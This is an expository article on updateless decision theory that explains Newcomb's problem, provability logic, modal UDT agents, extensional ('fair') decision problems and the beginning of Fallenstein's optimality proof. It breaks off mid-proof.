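# Structural assumptions on decision problems in updateless decision theory and their role in the proofs

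## Background: updateless agents, decision problems as programs, and provability logic

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice for agents whose surroundings may contain copies, simulations or predictions of them. Under UDT, an agent should choose the policy, a complete map from possible observations to actions, that does best according to its prior, the beliefs it had before it observed anything. Wei Dai first described the theory in 2009 on the forum LessWrong, and other researchers have since proved theorems about how well UDT agents perform. Those theorems hold only for restricted classes of decision problem. The most common restriction is that the outcome must depend on what the agent does and not on how it decides to do it. Many of the proofs use provability logic, a modal logic for reasoning about what a formal theory can prove.

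### Choosing by the prior

UDT competes with two older theories. Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an action by what it would cause, and evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an action by the expected utility conditional on taking it. Both use the beliefs that the agent holds at the moment of choice. The LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory* locates their trouble in dynamic inconsistency: in some cases the agent, offered the chance to commit itself early, would strictly prefer a different choice from the one it later makes. UDT avoids the conflict because the agent goes on using its prior. With U for utility, π for a policy and E for expectation under the prior, the agent picks

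π* = the policy π that maximizes E[U | π]

and then does whatever π* prescribes for the observation it has in fact made. (Dai's first version chose single actions instead of policies, which makes a difference only when there are observations to respond to.)

The same entry illustrates the idea with a threat. Alice announces that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and Bob steals something small. Carrying out the threat would now do Alice more harm than good, so CDT recommends letting it go. UDT evaluates the whole policy. If Bob rarely steals from people who carry out their threats, then being such a person rarely harms Alice, and UDT recommends following through even in the unlucky case where he has stolen.

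The expression E[U | π] is difficult to interpret when the agent is a deterministic program. Such an agent returns only one output, so asking what would have happened had it returned another means asking about a mathematical impossibility. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, discuss this problem under the name of logical counterfactuals, which they treat, alongside policy selection, as a promising path towards a decision procedure that artificial systems could approximate. A full version of UDT would also need a theory of logical uncertainty to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that the agent has not worked out, including its own actions, but no settled theory of this kind exists.

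Proof-based models of UDT avoid this by simplifying drastically. The agent knows the source code of its universe, so it is uncertain only about mathematics, where it relies only on what it can prove. The simplest models also omit observations, so a policy is just an action. These simplifications yield toy models that people can prove theorems about.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

In Newcomb's problem a predictor sets out two boxes. The first holds 1,000. The second holds 1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take the second box alone, and is otherwise empty. The agent then takes either the second box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends two-boxing, since the choice can no longer affect the contents.

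Vladimir Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, wrote the problem as a short program. In slightly different notation, with A() for the agent and 1 for the action of one-boxing:

```
def U():
    first = 1000
    second = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0   # the prediction
    if A() == 1:                          # the choice
        return second
    return first + second
```

The predictor here is a second call to the agent. Both calls run the same code and return the same value, so the result is 1,000,000 if A() returns 1 and 1,000 if it returns 2. The larger payoff of 1,001,000 would require the two calls to return different values.

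In this framework, universes and agents are both programs without inputs. A decision problem is a universe with a slot for an agent, and it returns an outcome once the slot is filled. A decision theory is an agent with a slot for the universe it faces.

U() can call A() and use its output, but A() cannot call U() to compute the outcome of each action, because U() would call A() again and neither call would ever return. Instead, A() searches for proofs about what the source code of U() does. It can contain the full source of both U() and itself by quining, the standard trick that lets a program contain a description of its own source code. A() can then refer to U() inside a quoted formula, such as "it is provable that if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000", without running it.

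Slepnev's agent, built on an idea he shares with Vladimir Nesov, does this with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that answers whether any given program halts. Such a device can settle whether a proof exists at all, with no limit on its length. The agent uses a formal system S and works in three steps:

1. If S proves that A() ≠ a for some action a, return a at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a utility u such that S proves "if A() = a then U() = u". Give up if some action has no such u.
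3. Return the action with the highest u.

The first step, known as the chicken rule, is there because an implication is true whenever its antecedent is false. If the agent does not take action a, then "if A() = a then U() = u" is true for every u. In Slepnev's illustration, it is also true that if the agent takes a, Santa appears. A proof of an implication that holds only because the agent does not take the action is called a spurious proof, and an agent that relied on one could reject a good action or choose a bad one.

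With the rule in place, the agent one-boxes. S proves from the text of U() alone that one-boxing gives 1,000,000 and two-boxing gives 1,000. Suppose S also proved that one-boxing gives 42. From the two results about one-boxing, S would then prove A() ≠ 1. The first step would make the agent return 1, so S would have proved a falsehood. Therefore, if S proves only truths, the agent finds no conflicting values, compares 1,000,000 with 1,000, and takes only the second box.

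### Peano arithmetic and the box

The usual choice for S is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers, with axioms for addition, multiplication and induction. Formulas, proofs and programs can all be coded as numbers, so PA can express statements about programs and about its own proofs. The notation □X stands for "X is provable in PA". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* sets out, the box obeys three conditions, which Martin Löb formulated in the 1950s:

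- If PA proves X, then PA proves □X.
- PA proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y).
- PA proves □X → □□X.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves □X → X only when it already proves X. So □X → X is not a fourth principle that PA proves for every X, even though everything PA proves is true.

To prove Löb's theorem, suppose PA proves □X → X. Gödel's diagonal lemma gives a sentence B for which PA proves B ↔ (□B → X). Putting a box in front of the left-to-right half and distributing it gives □B → (□□B → □X). The third condition gives □B → □□B, so PA proves □B → □X and, with the starting assumption, □B → X. Since PA proves that □B → X is equivalent to B, it proves B, hence □B, and hence X.

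Let ⊥ denote a contradiction and ⊤ a trivial truth, and take X to be ⊥. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which says that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it proves ⊥, meaning that it is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. An agent that reasons in PA therefore cannot use the step "I have a proof, therefore it is so" inside its own proofs, however obvious the step looks from outside.

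Gödel-Löb logic (GL) captures this behaviour of the box. It consists of ordinary propositional logic, the second condition above, the axiom □(□X → X) → □X, and two rules: modus ponens, and the rule that □X is a theorem whenever X is. Robert Solovay showed in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence obtained by substituting sentences for the formula's variables. One can therefore argue in whichever system is more convenient, and a computer can decide whether a given formula is a theorem of GL, which no computer can do for PA.

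Benja Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic* highlights one further rule because the later proofs use it so often. If GL proves X ↔ Y, then X may replace Y anywhere in a formula, including inside boxes. The rule requires a proof of the equivalence; it is not enough for X and Y to have the same truth value.

Agents sometimes need axioms beyond those of PA. Adding an axiom φ requires no new symbol, because PA + φ proves X exactly when PA proves φ → X. We can therefore write "X is provable in PA + φ" as □(φ → X), abbreviated □ᵩX. Several axioms can be combined into one conjunction. Useful axioms have to be sound, meaning true of the natural numbers. One example is ¬□⊥, which PA cannot prove.

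### Fixed points

When an agent reasons about a universe that contains it, the definitions become circular, because the action depends on what is provable about the outcome and the outcome depends on the action. The provability logic GL handles this circularity with its fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975.

A formula F(p) is modalized in p if every occurrence of p lies inside a box. The theorem states that for every such F there is a formula H, without p, for which GL proves H ↔ F(H). The solution is unique in the sense that GL proves H ↔ H′ for any two solutions H and H′. For example, when F(p) = ¬□p, a solution is a sentence equivalent to the statement that it is unprovable, and the theorem's procedure returns ¬□⊥, which expresses the consistency of PA.

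Without the restriction to boxes both halves fail. The equation p ↔ ¬p has no solution, and every formula solves p ↔ p.

Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* notes that the theorem extends to several equations at once. Decision theory needs this form, with one equation for each action. Fallenstein's primer adds that uniqueness also holds outside the modal language, in that any sentences of arithmetic that provably satisfy the equations are provably equivalent to the modal solution. Results about formulas therefore carry over to programs with a provability oracle. If PA proves that the program's behaviour satisfies the equations, the program does what the formulas prescribe, however the programmer arranged the self-reference.

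### Evaluating a formula level by level

For closed formulas, those without variables, there is a method of evaluation that needs no proofs at all. Picture a row of levels numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. A closed formula has a truth value at each of them. ⊤ is true everywhere and ⊥ nowhere, and the ordinary connectives work within each level in the ordinary way. The box looks downward:

□X is true at level n if X is true at every level below n.

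At level 0 there are no lower levels, so every boxed formula is true there, including □⊥. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Provability Logic* makes the same observation about the end-points of GL models in general. Level 0 behaves like a world in which PA is inconsistent and proves everything.

Two facts connect the levels with arithmetic. PA proves a closed formula exactly when the formula is true at every level. And a closed formula is true of the natural numbers exactly when it is true at all sufficiently high levels. (Every closed formula settles on one value eventually.) Some small cases:

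| Formula | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and up | In arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false | false | false |
| □□⊥ | true | true | false | false | false |
| ¬□⊥ | false | true | true | true | true, unprovable in PA |
| □¬□⊥ | true | false | false | false | false |

The third and fourth rows show the second incompleteness theorem. The consistency statement is false at level 0, so PA does not prove it, and the formula asserting that PA proves it is false from level 1 on.

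The same method finds fixed points and shows that they are unique. Take p ↔ ¬□p. At level 0, □p is true, so p is false. At level 1, □p depends only on level 0, where p is false, so □p is false and p is true. At every higher level, the failure at level 0 still makes □p false, so p is true. Thus p has the same value as ¬□⊥ at every level. The solution is unique because p occurs only inside a box, so its value at each level is determined by the levels below. If the equation is p ↔ □p instead, p is true at level 0, therefore at level 1, and so on at every level, so a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable.

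With an extra axiom φ, an agent checks X only at the lower levels where φ is true, because □(φ → X) is true at level n if X is true at all of those levels. The axiom ¬□⊥ is false only at level 0, so an agent that reasons in PA + ¬□⊥ checks every lower level except level 0.

### Problems and theories as formulas

Fallenstein's definitions express the parts of a decision problem in this language. They depend on one condition, that sequences of formulas be provably mutually exclusive and exhaustive. The formulas X₁, …, Xₖ meet this condition if GL proves that exactly one of them is true.

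A modal universe is a sequence O₁, …, Oₖ of closed formulas that meets the condition, where Oᵢ means that the i-th outcome occurs. The agent may be indifferent between some outcomes, so the definitions group outcomes into ranks, with rank 1 the best. Uⱼ means that some outcome of rank j occurs. For example, if the best outcomes are the second and fifth, U₁ is O₂ ∨ O₅. A modal agent is a sequence A₁, …, Aₘ of closed formulas that meets the same condition, where Aᵢ means that the agent takes action i.

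A modal decision problem is a universe with variables where the agent should be: a sequence P₁(a), …, Pₙ(a) that meets the condition, where a stands for the list a₁, …, aₘ. Newcomb's problem, with one-boxing as action 1, is

P₁(a) = a₁ and P₂(a) = ¬a₁,

where rank 1 is 1,000,000 and rank 2 is 1,000. Here a₁ stands outside any box, which corresponds to a universe that runs the agent. A problem may also contain □a₁, which corresponds to a predictor that looks for a proof that the agent one-boxes. The definition allows both, although they differ greatly in whether the outcome depends on the action alone.

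A modal decision theory is a sequence of formulas T₁(u), …, Tₘ(u), again provably mutually exclusive and exhaustive, with variables u₁, …, uₙ for the ranks. The formulas must also be fully modalized, meaning that every variable occurs only inside boxes. This requirement expresses in logic the rule against calling the universe.

To run theory T on problem P, substitute P into T. Each Pⱼ(a) then lies inside a box, and so does every aᵢ within it. The result is fully modalized even if P itself is not, and the fixed-point theorem applies. It yields an agent A for which GL proves

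Aᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P(A)) for every action i,

and the universe that goes with it is U = P(A). By uniqueness, any other solution takes provably the same action and gets provably the same rank of outcome. So it makes sense to speak of *the* result that a theory obtains on a problem, and therefore to ask whether another theory would have obtained a better one.

### Modal UDT

The idea of writing UDT in provability logic is Slepnev's, as the primer acknowledges. His starting point was a single equation,

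A ↔ □(A → O),

where A is the agent's action, true or false, and O is a desired outcome. The agent acts if and only if it is provable that acting brings about O. If O is A itself, the equation becomes A ↔ □(A → A), and A is true. If O is ¬A, then A → ¬A reduces to ¬A and the equation becomes A ↔ □¬A. By levels, A is true at level 0 and false from level 1 on, so in arithmetic A is false and O is true. In both cases the agent gets what it wants, once by acting and once by refraining. It fails if O is ⊥, but then no agent could succeed.

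With more actions and outcomes the equation grows into a search. In the version that Fallenstein uses, the agent reasons in PA, or in PA + φ for some chosen φ, and follows this procedure:

```
for rank j = 1, ..., n:            # best outcomes first
    for action i = 1, ..., m:
        if PA + φ proves "I take action i → I get rank j":
            return i
return 1                           # the default action
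```

It looks first for any action that provably leads to the best rank, then for any that provably leads to the second-best, and so on down. Ties go to the action with the lower number, and if no search succeeds the agent takes action 1. In formulas, for every action other than the default,

Aᵢ ↔ for some rank j, □ᵩ(Aᵢ → Uⱼ) is true and no earlier search succeeded.

The formula for action 1 is also true if every search fails. Exactly one action results, because either some search is the first to succeed or none succeeds, and this argument can be carried out in PA. The formulas for the agent and the universe appear only inside boxes, as the definition of a decision theory requires.

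In Newcomb's problem with one-boxing as action 1, the agent first searches for a proof of A₁ → U₁. Since U₁ is A₁, this implication is a tautology, so the agent one-boxes. The opposite numbering, with two-boxing as action 1 and one-boxing as action 2, is more instructive. The problem is then P₁(a) = a₂ and P₂(a) = ¬a₂. We assume the agent reasons in PA without extra axioms.

The first search is now for a proof of A₁ → U₁, that two-boxing yields the million. U₁ is A₂, and the two actions exclude each other, so A₁ → A₂ amounts to ¬A₁. The only way to prove that two-boxing pays a million is to prove that the agent does not two-box, which would make the proof spurious. If this search fails, the second is for a proof of A₂ → U₂'s better rival, A₂ → U₁, which is the tautology A₂ → A₂ and always succeeds. The rest of the procedure never comes into play, and the agent's equations reduce to

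A₁ ↔ □¬A₁ and A₂ ↔ ¬□¬A₁.

At level 0 every boxed formula is true, so □¬A₁ is true and the agent two-boxes, which makes ¬A₁ false at that level. At every higher level, □¬A₁ requires ¬A₁ to be true at level 0, so □¬A₁ is false and the agent one-boxes. The agent's action in arithmetic is its action at high levels, so it one-boxes and receives the million.

A₁ has the same row of values as □⊥. PA therefore cannot prove that this agent one-boxes, because such a proof would amount to a proof of PA's consistency. The agent depends on PA's inability to prove this, since a proof that it does not two-box would have made it two-box. The order of the search thus serves the same purpose as the chicken rule in Slepnev's 2011 agent, without a separate instruction.

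PA + ¬□⊥ proves that the original agent one-boxes, but giving the agent the axiom ¬□⊥ does not close the gap. The new agent searches for proofs in the stronger theory, so its equation is A₁ ↔ □(¬□⊥ → ¬A₁). At level 0 it two-boxes as before. At level 1 the only lower level is 0, where ¬□⊥ is false and the implication therefore holds, so the box is true and the agent two-boxes again. At level 2 the check also covers level 1, where the agent two-boxed, so the box is false and the agent one-boxes from there on.

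| Agent reasons in | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and up | Payoff in arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA | two-box | one-box | one-box | 1,000,000 |
| PA + ¬□⊥ | two-box | two-box | one-box | 1,000,000 |
| PA + ⊥ | two-box | two-box | two-box | 1,000 |

The last row shows why the added axiom has to be sound. Everything follows from ⊥, so the first search succeeds at every level, and the agent takes both boxes because it has proved from a false axiom that they contain a million.

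## What it means for an outcome to depend only on the action

A decision problem is extensional if any two agents that take the same action on it get the same outcome. Much of the literature calls such problems "fair". The word "extensional" comes from logic, where two functions are extensionally equal if they return the same value for every input, however they compute it. In Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem, an agent that one-boxes after a long calculation receives 1,000,000, and so does an agent whose whole code is "return 1".

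Fallenstein's formula states the condition in provability logic. Let a = a₁, …, aₘ and b = b₁, …, bₘ stand for the actions of two agents, and let a ↔ b abbreviate the conjunction of a₁ ↔ b₁, …, aₘ ↔ bₘ. A problem P is provably extensional if GL proves

(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

For Newcomb's problem in the form P₁(a) = a₁ and P₂(a) = ¬a₁, this condition is a propositional tautology, so GL proves it. The same is true of every problem in which no variable appears inside a box, because the ordinary connectives depend only on truth values.

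### Why the substitution rule is not enough

Two agents can take the same action without this being provable in PA. GL's substitution rule applies only to provably equivalent formulas, so it does not make every modal problem extensional.

Fallenstein's counterexample uses ⊤ and ¬□⊥. Both are true in arithmetic, so they have the same truth value. With a box in front they come apart: □⊤ is true, and □¬□⊥ is false by the second incompleteness theorem. If GL proved

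(⊤ ↔ ¬□⊥) → (□⊤ ↔ □¬□⊥),

it would also prove the simpler equivalent ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥, which means that if PA is consistent, then PA proves its own consistency. That is false, and GL proves only truths.

The counterexample turns directly into a decision problem, one that rewards an agent for *provably* taking action 1:

P₁(a) = □a₁ and P₂(a) = ¬□a₁.

Consider two agents with two actions each. The first is the constant agent, with A₁ = ⊤ and A₂ = ⊥. The second has A₁ = ¬□⊥ and A₂ = □⊥, so it takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if not.

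| Formula | Level 0 | Level 1 and up | In arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant agent: A₁ | true | true | takes action 1 |
| Constant agent: □A₁ | true | true | gets the best outcome |
| Other agent: A₁ | false | true | takes action 1 |
| Other agent: □A₁ | true | false | gets the second-best outcome |

The second agent has already appeared, although it may look contrived. When two-boxing had the lower number, modal UDT one-boxed in Newcomb's problem exactly where ¬□⊥ is true, and PA could not prove that it would one-box.

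GL does prove a weaker formula, with an extra premise:

(a ↔ b) ∧ □(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b)).

So on every modal problem, extensional or not, two agents get the same outcome if PA proves that they act alike.

### Extensional in fact, but not provably

A problem can satisfy the condition in arithmetic without GL proving it. Take a universe that runs the agent in the normal case, but goes by proofs about the agent if PA proves its own inconsistency:

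P₁(a) = (¬□□⊥ ∧ a₁) ∨ (□□⊥ ∧ □a₁) and P₂(a) = ¬P₁(a).

PA does not prove its own inconsistency, so □□⊥ is false and P₁(a) has the same truth value as a₁ for every agent. The problem is therefore extensional. But at level 1, □□⊥ is true and the outcome depends on □a₁. Both agents in the table take action 1 at this level, yet □A₁ is true there for the constant agent and false for the other. The extensionality formula therefore fails at level 1, so GL does not prove it.

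The distinction matters because modal UDT acts on what it can prove. An agent can use the fact that its problem is extensional in its proofs only if that fact is itself provable.

### The normal form

Every provably extensional problem has a simple form. Let χ(i) be the agent that takes action i, whose i-th formula is ⊤ and whose other formulas are all ⊥. Let a be any list of action formulas of which exactly one is true.

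1. Suppose that aᵢ is true. All the other actions are then false, so a ↔ χ(i).
2. GL proves the extensionality formula for arbitrary a and b, so χ(i) may take the place of b. This gives P(a) ↔ P(χ(i)), and in particular Pⱼ(a) ↔ Pⱼ(χ(i)) for every rank j.
3. Since exactly one aᵢ is true, Pⱼ(a) is true exactly when Pⱼ(χ(i)) is true for that i.

Together these steps yield the normal form:

Pⱼ(a) ↔ (a₁ ∧ Pⱼ(χ(1))) ∨ … ∨ (aₘ ∧ Pⱼ(χ(m))).

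For any modal agent this equivalence is a theorem of GL, because the second step started from a theorem. The substitution rule therefore lets the right-hand side replace the left even inside the boxes of a decision theory, and every theory acts provably the same on both versions of the problem. If the extensionality were merely true, the equivalence would hold in arithmetic but might not survive inside a box. (The new formulas are mutually exclusive and exhaustive only when the actions are, but every modal agent meets that condition.)

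Conversely, any problem in normal form is provably extensional, since all its variables are outside boxes. So a provably extensional problem may contain □a₁ in its original statement, but only in ways that GL can eliminate. For example, a₁ ∧ □(a₁ ∨ ¬a₁) reduces to a₁, because the boxed part is provable whatever the agent does.

The formulas Pⱼ(χ(i)) contain no variables. Together they make up a payoff table, which assigns one rank to each action. In Newcomb's problem P₁(χ(1)) is ⊤ and P₁(χ(2)) is ⊥, and anyone can read off the best action. But the entries may themselves contain boxes, and then the table can be hard to work out. Consider a problem that gives the best outcome to action 1 if PA is consistent and to action 2 if it is not:

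P₁(a) = (a₁ ∧ ¬□⊥) ∨ (a₂ ∧ □⊥) and P₂(a) = ¬P₁(a).

Action 1 is the right choice, but PA cannot prove that P₁(χ(1)), which is ¬□⊥, is true. Modal UDT reasoning in plain PA goes wrong here:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search to succeed | A₁ → U₁ | A₂ → U₁ | A₁ → U₂ | A₂ → U₂ |
| Action | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Rank obtained | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

At level 0, □⊥ is true, so every search succeeds, and the agent takes action 1 and gets rank 2. This result refutes A₁ → U₁ for all higher levels. At level 1 the agent takes action 2, which refutes A₂ → U₁. The action at level 2 refutes A₁ → U₂ in the same way, leaving only A₂ → U₂. So in arithmetic the agent takes action 2 and misses the best outcome, although the problem is provably extensional.

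With the extra axiom ¬□⊥, the first search succeeds at every level and the agent takes action 1. This remedy generalizes to axioms of the form ¬□ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ⊥ is ⊥ with n boxes in front. According to a comment under *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, for every modal formula there is some n such that ¬□ⁿ⊥ decides it. This holds for closed formulas because each one eventually settles on one value. The axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ is false below level n and true from there on, so a large enough n excludes all the levels at which the value still changes. A strong enough consistency axiom therefore decides the whole payoff table, and the optimality theorem for modal UDT relies on such an axiom.

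### A predictor that runs the agent and one that looks for a proof

Informal statements of Newcomb's problem specify only that the predictor is reliable. A formalization in the modal language must also specify how the prediction is determined, and whether the problem is extensional depends on that choice.

A predictor that runs the agent fills the second box if a₁ is true. The prediction and the choice are then the same formula, and the normal form applies. A predictor that reasons about the agent looks for a proof instead. A strict predictor fills the box only if PA proves that the agent one-boxes. A lenient predictor fills it unless PA proves that the agent two-boxes. The payoffs below come from four fixed agents. Two choose unconditionally, and the other two make their choice if PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove.

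| Agent | Predictor runs the agent | Strict proof search | Lenient proof search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one-boxes | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| One-boxes, unprovably | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Always two-boxes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two-boxes, unprovably | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

Only the predictor that runs the agent gives equal payoffs for equal choices. The strict predictor can leave a one-boxer with an empty box, and the lenient predictor can pay a two-boxer 1,001,000, which was impossible when the universe ran the agent twice. Both predictors prove only true statements and err only when there is no proof to find, so their reliability depends on the agent they are predicting.

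### Four kinds of dependence

Extensional problems are the narrowest of several classes of decision problem. The classes differ in how much two agents must have in common to be guaranteed the same outcome.

| The outcome depends on | Agents sure to get the same outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|
| the action | those that take the same action | Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent |
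| the whole policy | those that would act alike on every possible observation | blackmail by someone who predicts the response |
| provable facts about the agent | those that PA proves to act alike | Newcomb's problem with a predictor that looks for a proof |
| source code or running time | those that run the same program in the same way | a prize for choosing by alphabetical order |

Each class contains the classes above it in the table. Two runs of the same program provably act alike. PA proves only truths, so agents that provably act alike have the same policy. Agents with the same policy take the same action when they observe the same thing.

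If there are no observations, the first two classes are the same. They differ in the blackmail case from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). A blackmailer can start a program that will publish damaging information, costing her and the agent 1,000,000 each, unless the agent pays her 1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent would pay on receiving her letter. An agent that would refuse never gets the letter, so its outcome depends on what it would do in a situation that does not arise. In *Updateless decision theories* (2016), Yudkowsky accordingly assigns updateless theories the wider class of "cases where my payoff depends on my behavior given any kind of sense input". A theory that updates on its observations gets a narrower class, in which only the agent's response to what it has observed affects the payoff.

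In every problem in Fallenstein's modal language, the outcome depends at most on the agent's action and on what is provable about the agent. The formulas can express that PA proves something about the agent, but not how long the agent takes or how its code is arranged. Problems written as ordinary programs can depend on those details too. In Agent Simulates Predictor, for example, the predictor has limited computing power and can reliably predict only agents below a certain complexity. Two agents may then make the same choice but get different outcomes because one of them is too complicated to predict.

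A reply to the 2019 forum question *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* shows how much the definition of fairness depends on the setting. The commenter had defined three basically equivalent classes of fair problem for UDT: single-player games in extensive form (games written as trees of moves), programs with a halting oracle, and formulas of provability logic. He had found no such class for programs without an oracle, and Agent Simulates Predictor did not translate into any of his three. Another commenter considered the problem fair if it recurs many times and the predictor learns from earlier rounds, because the predictor then eventually learns the agent's policy whatever the source code, and only the policy matters.

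### From decision-determined problems to fair ones

The search for a definition began with a dispute over Newcomb's problem. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that if a predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich, and that this is no argument against CDT. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, replied by distinguishing two kinds of predictor. One hates the followers of some theory Q, inspects each agent at 7 a.m., and leaves the box empty for every Q-agent, so Q-agents do badly whatever they choose. Newcomb's predictor responds only to the predicted choice, so anyone who one-boxes for any reason gets the million.

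Yudkowsky called a problem "decision-determined", or "algorithm-invariant", if "all agents who make the same decision receive the same payoff", whichever algorithm produced the decision. The version of Newcomb's problem that Robert Nozick published in 1969 does not meet this definition, because he added in a footnote that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin.

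An outcome can depend on more than the action even if everyone on record who took the same action got the same outcome. Yudkowsky's example has two vaccines, A and B, and two genotypes. Vaccine A makes everyone sick for a week. Vaccine B makes people of the first genotype sick for a month and people of the second sick for a day. If only people of the first genotype have ever chosen B, then everyone on record who chose A was sick for a week and everyone who chose B was sick for a month. Yet people of the second genotype who know the facts would be foolish to choose A.

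He therefore placed the condition on the mechanism, the step-by-step computation of the outcome. At each step, "you cannot refer to any property of an agent except the decision-type", meaning the kind of choice the agent makes at a decision it actually faces in the problem. Newcomb's problem uses the decision-type twice, once to fill the box and once to open it. A mechanism may also involve chance. If the predictor fills the box for one-boxers with 90% probability, one-boxers receive different amounts, but the mechanism is still decision-determined.

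Fallenstein's formula treats the vaccine example differently because it quantifies over all possible agents, not only those on record. For modal problems, the normal form connects the two approaches, since whenever GL proves that equal actions lead to equal outcomes, there is an equivalent mechanism that refers to the agent only through its action. These formulas do not represent chance.

Yudkowsky also defined a narrower class of "action-determined" problems, whose mechanism may refer only to "an action the agent has already actually taken". He argued that no agent can outperform a follower of CDT on these problems. Newcomb's problem is outside the class because the predictor moves before the agent does. "Action" has a different meaning in extensional problems, where it corresponds to Yudkowsky's decision-type. Modal formulas don't specify when an action happens, so a₁ stands equally for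 a choice and for an earlier run of the same choice.

Yudkowsky constructed an agent named Gloria to show what the wider class makes possible. She knows the mapping from decision-types to outcomes, or to lotteries over outcomes, and makes the decision with the highest expected utility. No agent can systematically outperform her on a decision-determined problem, because the mapping is the same for every agent. The argument is short because Gloria already knows the true mapping. Modal UDT has to prove the facts it needs about the mapping, and the consistency example above shows that it can fail to do so.

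Gloria also does not address mixed cases. In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he expects a reward afterwards, which he judges from the traveller's face and voice. Some people blush more readily than others who would make the same choice, so the outcome depends partly on the decision and partly on other traits. Yudkowsky called such problems "decision-contaminated".

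Soares and Fallenstein gave a reason to count a prediction as an instance of the decision. They argued that an agent considering an alternative should vary the logical output of its algorithm, not the physical output of its hardware. The output then changes in every system that runs the algorithm, including the copy inside a predictor.

By 2017, the term in use was "fair". In *Fair problem class*, Yudkowsky called a class of problems fair if an agent's choices and policies determine what it receives and its algorithm has no direct effect. Paying $10 for choosing X is fair, but paying it only if the agent chose X because X comes first in the alphabet is unfair, even though the choice is the same.

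Yudkowsky and Soares used this notion to argue for functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would be best. They claimed that FDT appears superior to CDT and EDT whenever the agent has accurate beliefs and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves "in the dilemma at hand". The quoted phrase excludes problems where the outcome depends on how the agent would behave in other dilemmas, such as one in which a mind reader pays 1,000,000 to anyone who would two-box in Newcomb's problem.

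Yudkowsky and Soares presented this definition as informal and left open whether anyone could make fairness precise. A footnote describes one obstacle, a game in which someone has a copy of Fiona, who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. Fiona always loses, while agents with other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares regarded the game as intuitively unfair to Fiona and suggested comparing her result with that of Carl, who follows CDT, in a game that punishes acting like Carl. They knew of no principled, general way to convert one game into the other. Extensionality does not exclude Fiona's game, because the copy's action is fixed and everyone who takes that action receives the same punishment.

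## Optimality proofs for agents that search for proofs

If its axioms are too weak, modal UDT can miss the best action even on a provably extensional problem. Fallenstein proved that for each provably extensional modal problem P, there is a sound closed formula φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA + φ, gets the best outcome that any modal agent can get on P.

In this theorem, the axiom φ is chosen after the problem is fixed, so it may depend on the problem. Problems built to defeat a given agent show that no single φ works for every problem.

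Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran proved an earlier version of the result, for UDT with a limit on the length of its proofs, during Easwaran's two-day visit to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The modal version is simpler because its agent has no such limit. It adds the axiom φ to the agent that Slepnev, posting on the forum as cousin_it (2017), defined in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. In a comment on that post, Fallenstein welcomed the move to modal logic because it lets researchers compare UDT with other modal agents in one framework.

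### The payoff map as an axiom

Recall that χ(i) is the agent that takes action i unconditionally. If we put χ(i) into the problem, exactly one of the formulas P₁(χ(i)), …, Pₙ(χ(i)) is true. Let f(i) be the rank j for which Pⱼ(χ(i)) is true. The function f is then the complete payoff table of the problem.

The simplest way to give the agent strong enough axioms is to tell it this table:

φ = P_f(1)(χ(1)) ∧ P_f(2)(χ(2)) ∧ … ∧ P_f(m)(χ(m)).

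This formula has no variables, and it is true because f records the true payoffs. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs the agent, φ is a tautology, so the agent needs no axioms beyond PA. In the earlier problem that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if not, f(1) = 1 and f(2) = 2. Both P₁(χ(1)) and P₂(χ(2)) reduce to ¬□⊥, so φ is ¬□⊥, the same axiom that corrected the agent's mistake on this problem.

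φ describes only what the constant agents get, so it does not give UDT the answer on its own. UDT is a different agent with different formulas, and it searches for proofs about its own outcome. To use φ, it needs a proof that taking the same action as a constant agent would lead to the same outcome.

### The proof

Let A be the formulas for the action UDT takes on P when φ is its extra axiom, and let U = P(A) be the formulas for the resulting outcome. Let j\* be the best rank that f assigns to any action, and let i\* be the lowest-numbered action with that rank. The proof shows that UDT takes action i\*.

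**The best possible rank is j\*.** Any modal agent B takes exactly one action. If it takes action i, then B ↔ χ(i) is true. By extensionality, P(B) ↔ P(χ(i)), so B gets rank f(i). So no agent does better than j\*, and the constant agent χ(i\*) achieves j\*. This step requires only that extensionality be true.

**PA + φ proves that action i\* leads to rank j\*.** The derivation takes place inside PA + φ:

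1. Suppose A_i\*, that the agent takes action i\*.
2. The agent takes exactly one action, so A ↔ χ(i\*).
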